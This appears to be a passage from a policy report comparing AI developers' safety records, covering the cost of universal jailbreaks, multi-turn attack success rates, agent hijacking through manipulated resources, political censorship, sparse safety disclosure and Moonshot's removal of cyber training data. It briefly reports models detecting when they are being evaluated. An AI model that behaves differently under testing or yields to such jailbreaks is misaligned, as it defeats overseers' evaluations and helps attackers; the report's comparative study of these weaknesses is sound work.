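FAR.AI found an even wider spread when it tested four American models under identical conditions in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain cost $58, and finding one for cyber requests alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6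 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

The most resistant models therefore cost at least 240 times as much to break as the least resistant. These figures apply to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools with little effort. An expert could do better, and for some models expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by ten. The difference in cost is still strong evidence that leading companies' protections differ greatly. According to FAR.AI, other developers already use defences against every weakness it found, so Google and xAI could have done better with known methods.

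Cisco's May 2026 report on 15 closed American models shows that filters alone do not explain such differences. Cisco says its tests measured the base models, without the content filters of finished products. It sent each model 2,006 single-message attacks and held longer conversations in which the attacker adapted to the model's answers.

| Model | ASR, single message | ASR, several messages |
|---|---|---|
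| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Lowest of the 15 models | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| Highest of the 15 models | 64.9% | 88.3% |

In longer conversations, attacks succeeded least often against Nova 2 Lite, a small Amazon model, rather than a flagship from a leading laboratory. Longer conversations did not make every model more vulnerable. The success rate against Amazon's Nova Lite was 35 percentage points lower than with single-message attacks. Cisco warns that the order of the models could change in a new run, but the 80-point range is too wide for a new run to eliminate.

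American models do not always resist hijacking better either. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested attacks that manipulate the resources an agent relies on, using the same agent software and settings for every model. The attacks succeeded 89.6% of the time against GPT-5.5, 84.1% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 82.8% against Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The twelvefold gap CAISI found in 2025 therefore does not hold for every type of hijacking or for newer models.

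### Country, openness and lag

CAISI's 2025 comparison of R1-0528 with GPT-5 or Opus 4 cannot show why the DeepSeek model did worse, because the models differ in several ways at once. DeepSeek is Chinese, released its weights, was behind the frontier, and had no filter around its model in the test. If each of these adds a fixed amount to the attack success rate, then

gap = effect of country + effect of open weights + effect of lag + effect of filters.

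The gap of 86 percentage points measures only the combined effect of these factors. Any one of the four could account for most of it, and so could a fifth, the effort a particular company puts into safety. Separating them requires models that break the usual pattern, such as American open-weight models and Chinese closed ones.

Llama 4 Maverick is an American open-weight model that trailed the leaders. It scored 0.66 on HarmBench, almost the same as the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is evidence against openness as the main cause of differences in safety scores. It also scored 0.19 higher than R1, another open-weight follower. This comparison includes only one company from each country, so the difference could equally come from the country or the company.

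In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Doubao 1.8, a closed model from the Chinese company ByteDance, and four other models under the same protocol. The table shows the percentage of safe responses.

| Model | Country | Weights | Standard benchmarks | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | US | Closed | 92% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | Closed | 88% | 41% |
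| Grok 4.1 Fast | US | Closed | 67% | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL | China | Open | 80% | 33% |
| Doubao 1.8 | China | Closed | 82% | 31% |

The two Chinese models, Doubao and Qwen3-VL, did worst under attack, even though Doubao's weights are closed. But both did clearly better than Grok on standard benchmarks. The researchers used a Qwen model to remove easy questions from three of the five benchmarks. The remaining questions may be especially hard for Qwen models, so Qwen3-VL's benchmark score could be too low.

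xAI is difficult to classify. It started in 2023 and caught up with much older laboratories in about two years, which makes it look like a fast follower, but by mid-2025 Grok 4 was itself among the leading models. If xAI counts as a follower, Grok's poor results support the claim that companies in a hurry neglect safety, and they do so without involving China or open weights. If it counts as a leader, they are evidence against the claim. Google's results are easier to interpret, because nobody would call Google a newcomer and its models were also far easier to break than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

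| Model | Country | Weights | Position | Comparison | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | China | Open | Follower | 94% jailbroken, against 8% for American models | Country, openness, lag or filters |
| gpt-oss | US | Open | Follower | Probably close to the closed American models | Against openness |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | Open | Follower | Level with Gemini 2.5 Pro on HarmBench | Against openness |
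| Doubao 1.8 | China | Closed | Follower | Slightly less safe under attack than the open Qwen3-VL | Country or lag, not openness |
| Grok-4 | US | Closed | Disputed | Far below GPT-5 on HarmBench | Company effort, and perhaps haste |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | Closed | Leader | Under $300 to break, against over $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Company effort |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | Open | Follower | 9.6% jailbroken, against 45.3% for V3.2-Speciale | Training choices within a company |

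These comparisons suggest that a company's own choices affect safety more than whether it releases weights. Being Chinese or being a follower may also have an effect, but the comparisons cannot separate the two because every Chinese developer in them is also a follower.

### What a fair test would compare

Filters are the largest known distortion in these comparisons. In DeepSeek's jailbreak test, adding a filter moved R1 from far behind o1 to ahead of it. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 tested the American models with filters and GLM-5.2 without one, so it could show a large gap even if the companies had trained their models equally well.

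A fair test would compare the models without any filters and, separately, the hosted services with their filters on. CAISI already had versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards switched off, but used them only to measure capability. It could run the same jailbreaks on those versions. It could also test Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own services, as FAR.AI did with V4-Pro. For open-weight models, testers would also need to measure how much it costs to remove the refusals from the weights.

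The test should also match followers with leaders of equal capability. Companies have more reason to add strong safeguards as their models become more dangerous, so a follower may have weaker safeguards than the newest American model because it poses less risk, not because its developer has a lower standard. By CAISI's estimates, DeepSeek V4 Pro should be compared with GPT-5, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. If GLM-5.2 refused harmful requests as well as GPT-5.2 had, Z.ai would be meeting the leaders' standard about six months late. Comparing models available on the same day is still useful for predicting which one a malicious user would choose.

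R1 and o1 come closest to a pair matched in capability. R1 did much worse than o1 in both DeepSeek's test and Cisco's 2025 test, so its lag behind newer models cannot explain the gap, though filters may have helped o1. Testers have published few comparisons of similarly capable 2026 models. CAISI's safeguard tests included Claude Opus 4.6, which was about as good as GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks, but CAISI tested Opus only with its filters on.

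Each model should face the same attack budget, and testers should score how useful its answers are and how often it refuses legitimate work. Otherwise a model could get a good safety score by being unhelpful to everyone. The test would also need many companies, because models from the same developer share much of their training and are not independent evidence. Suppose it included four followers and four leaders, and every follower did worse than every leader. If follower status made no difference, chance alone would produce this result once in

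C(8, 4) = 70

tests, which would be fairly strong evidence. The low scores of Gemini and Grok make such a clean separation unlikely, so detecting a smaller average difference would take more developers than have yet come close to the frontier.

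## Censorship, disclosure and release decisions: which norms followers adopt

Jailbreak scores are only indirect evidence of a developer's choices about safety. More direct evidence comes from how developers control the way their models answer political questions, what they publish about their tests and whether they change a model before releasing its weights. Chinese developers have obeyed strict rules on political content and published very little about safety, although one recently limited a model's hacking ability before release.

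### Party-aligned answers

In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The test used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Ticong reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. The gap was therefore about twofold in English and four- to sixfold in Chinese.

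CAISI later ran an expanded version of the test on Kimi K2 Thinking, scoring each model by the average share of party talking points its answers agreed with. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, level with R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Its score fell to 7% in English and was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these scores with the September ones because it had added questions, so the new scores do not show that Kimi K2 Thinking was more censored than V3.1.

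Developers may train their models more thoroughly on sensitive questions in Chinese, the language of their domestic users. The models may also pick up party positions from Chinese text that censors have already filtered. This text is unlikely to be the full explanation, because American models are also trained on Chinese text and agreed with far fewer talking points. But Chinese developers probably use more of it, and CAISI's scores cannot separate the effects of deliberate training from bias picked up from the text.

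ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* describes how Chinese companies control political answers through both value-alignment training and keyword filters on hosted services. Ticong notes that the weights CAISI tested run locally, where these filters don't apply, which suggests that the party-aligned answers came from the model itself.

Further training can remove much of this censorship. The American search company Perplexity offered its subscribers a version of R1 with additional training against censorship, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding mentions in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. A business that wants R1's abilities without the censorship can do the same, but most users will run the model as DeepSeek released it.

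Political training may also affect unrelated work. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with severe vulnerabilities in 19% of ordinary tests, and in 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app cannot explain the difference. It did not conclude that DeepSeek intended the effect. A model that learns to treat some subjects as undesirable might do worse work whenever they come up.

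### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the measures require services offered to the Chinese public to uphold core socialist values, and developers to complete a content security assessment before launch. By April 2025, 346 services had filed with the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to Compliance Week. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, attributes DeepSeek's censorship to Chinese law. The rules cover domestic services, but when a company trains one model for everybody, foreign users also get a model with that political training.

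The assessment examines what a model says, not its dangerous capabilities. Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming either. They depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reporting to the government, according to an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. DeepSeek thus had a much stronger legal reason to control R1's political answers than to test whether R1 would help with a cyberattack.

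DeepSeek clearly had the staff and methods to steer a model away from chosen subjects, so it could have trained R1 to refuse more direct requests for help with weapons. Resistance to jailbreaks is a harder problem, and R1's censorship does not show that DeepSeek could have solved it. Most people who ask about a forbidden subject ask directly, whereas Cisco's program kept rewording its requests until one worked. The difference is large in the newer Chinese models, which refuse nearly all direct harmful requests but still give way to jailbreaks.

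Forbidden political questions are also easier to recognise than harmful technical ones. A list of names, places and events will catch many of them, while a question about a software flaw may come from an attacker or from the person repairing it. Still, the censorship weakens when the user changes language, and Perplexity could reduce it with further training. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the financial technology company Ant Group also found that 6% of R1's written reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk.

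### What followers publish

Chinese developers rarely publish safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the 31 had a result published at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases, though the companies may have tested some of them privately.

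Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that as of 2025, 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. That is 23% of companies, compared with SemiAnalysis's figure of 3.6% of releases. Counting releases makes the record look worse because the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's count averaged about 95 releases each, and a thorough report on a flagship model counts the same as a note on a minor variant. The timing is harder to excuse, since in 22 of the 31 cases with a published result, the model was available before the result was.

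Developers that don't publish a safety result are not always hiding a bad one. For GLM-5.2, Z.ai published coding scores and compared the model with Anthropic's, but CAISI found nothing from Z.ai on cyber capabilities, safeguards or agent security, where the model later did well. Z.ai's failure to advertise this strength suggests that it either had not run such tests or did not expect customers to care.

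Disclosure was also patchy outside China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, out of seven companies, reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities. xAI was among the four that did not. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked the same three companies highest and the French developer Mistral last. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute calls inadequate safety a global problem rather than a regional one.

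Mistral trails the leaders and is neither Chinese nor American, so its last place fits the claim that followers do less about safety, whatever their country. It ranked last despite being based in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than most places. Meta's rise shows that a company behind the frontier can improve within a year.

### Testing by the Chinese state

CAICT has tested Chinese models since April 2024. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and two from DeepSeek. It rated two high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable". It also reported that harmful output under attack had risen by 200% for one unnamed Chinese reasoning model.

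These ratings are evidence that a Chinese state institute looks for serious weaknesses and finds them. They put little public pressure on any particular company, though, because CAICT usually does not name the developers behind its scores, as ChinAI's *Abandoned?* notes of CAICT's quarterly updates. A customer who reads that two models are high risk can't tell which ones to avoid. Companies also register voluntarily and receive certificates, so those that expect to do badly can stay away. Private feedback may still lead tested companies to fix problems.

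China has been building more institutions of this kind. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's self-declared counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities began work in July 2026 on a state-led safety benchmark that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. Such tests may overstate how safe models are in normal use, because Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when they are being evaluated (reported by Constantin).

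### Moonshot's removal of cyber data

While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version whose weights it planned to release, but kept the general coding tasks.

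Moonshot measured the effect on an unpublished test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Within three attempts, a version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%.

Because each model had three attempts, the drop in ability may be larger than 9.5 points suggests. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the chance of success on a single attempt would be

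1 − (1 − 0.905)^(1/3) ≈ 54% with the data, and

1 − (1 − 0.810)^(1/3) ≈ 43% without it.

Even on this more generous reading, the released model was still capable of attacks and outperformed its predecessor, K3. The method's main advantage is that it still works after the weights are released. Users can easily remove a refusal, but they need suitable data and more training to restore missing knowledge.

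Moonshot also says it aims not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted by AsiaOne. The company says that K3.1 Pro is weaker at cyber tasks than proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. This comparison leaves out the filters that come with the proprietary models but not with K3.1 Pro's weights. Without such filters, an open model can give attackers new capabilities even if it isn't the most capable model available.

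### Whether a lead protects safety

Amodei argued in his interview with ChinaTalk that careful development depends on being ahead. If American and Chinese developers are evenly matched, he said, neither side has much reason to slow down, because AI is too valuable economically and militarily. With a two-year lead, American companies could spend six months making their models safe and still be ahead. He favours restricting chip exports because this widens the lead without requiring the leaders to speed up, which would leave less time for safety.

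A developer that leads by *L* months and pauses for *t* months while its rivals keep their pace has *L* − *t* months left. In Amodei's example, a six-month pause cuts a 24-month lead to 18 months. CAISI estimates that the US leads China by eight months, and the same pause would cut that to two. By Raschka's latest count, the best closed models are about three months ahead of the best open-weight models, so the pause would put the leaders about three months behind. Amodei's argument therefore depends on widening the lead, and Anthropic's *2028* says that stricter policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

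The calculation assumes that followers make progress independently, but *2028* also says that Chinese laboratories stay close partly by distilling American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models. To the extent that this is true, a pause in American releases would slow the followers too, leaving the leaders time for more safety work than the calculation implies.

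Ding doubts that a large American lead necessarily produces safer outcomes. He cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues on AI races in which teams do not know how far along their rivals are. In their model, adding competitors makes the race more dangerous when capability is low but less dangerous when it is higher. Ding also warns that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, which could be a problem if governments later want to verify safety agreements through features built into chips. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published by China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, lends that warning some support, as it criticizes Anthropic for recommending tougher measures instead of dialogue.

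The weakest part of Anthropic's argument is the inference that a company with a lead will use the extra time for safety. A company can have that time and still not be careful, as the low resistance of xAI's and Google's models to jailbreaks suggests.

Developers can do some safety work with almost no lead over competitors. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that proposed testing requirements might cost OpenAI $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25–75 billion needed to train a future flagship model, although people at AI companies told the author that most of the burden would come from things like complexity and personnel. The proportion would be higher for a follower; if training cost $500 million, for instance, the same tests would add 5%. But Cisco found R1's weakness for less than $50, so neither money nor time can explain why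 a follower would skip basic checks.

### Whether leaders' safeguards can bind

An attacker will choose the easiest model that is good enough for the task. For a task that needs ability *a*, the cost of getting help is therefore

cost(*a*) = the lowest cost of breaking any available model with ability of at least *a*.

In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 was far cheaper to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models can do a task, strengthening GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards further would not stop an attacker, who would use Grok instead. Stronger safeguards matter for a task only until a follower releases a model with weaker safeguards that can also do it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) makes the related point that when many companies can build powerful AI, the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards each of them adopts.

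Some leading developers' rules allow them to change their safety requirements in response to a competitor's release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar provision, and committed Anthropic to pressing the US government for regulation if the company lowered its safeguards for this reason.

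The reasoning behind these clauses is that one more weakly protected model adds little danger once a similar one is available. Moonshot uses nearly the same argument in saying that its open weights do not extend the frontier. A leader can therefore cite a follower's release to justify relaxing its standards, while the follower cites the leader's model to justify the release. Each decision may look harmless by itself while the general standard falls. OpenAI's requirement to announce any adjustment gives partial protection, because governments and customers would at least know about the change.

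### Customers and regulators

Amodei is more optimistic about how safety norms spread among Western companies. He argues that when one developer voluntarily sets an example, the others follow because legislators could otherwise single them out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls this a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. He told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, but doubted that the same pressure could work between the United States and China, since no single law binds both.

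Customers have so far applied little of this pressure. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, customisable and perform nearly as well as frontier models. Much of this use is hard to track, so a customer further down the supply chain may not know that a product contains such a model and therefore cannot ask for a safer one.

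Outside institutions have had more influence on developers when they controlled something the developers wanted. Chinese developers accepted political content rules because they could not launch a public service in China otherwise. DeepSeek published detailed safety tests of R1 when *Nature*'s reviewers asked for changes to its paper. DeepSeek had reason to comply in both cases whether or not it admired the leading laboratories' norms.

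Regulation may also have influenced Moonshot. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* recounts a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. In October, about a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, China proposed banning exports of AI-driven technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find software flaws. This proposal cannot have prompted Moonshot to filter its training data, because the filtering must have started well before then, but Moonshot may have anticipated similar rules.

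Compliance Week argues that Beijing could extend its existing content security assessment to dangerous capabilities without a new legal theory, and would only need standards that define which models need review and what evidence their developers must file.
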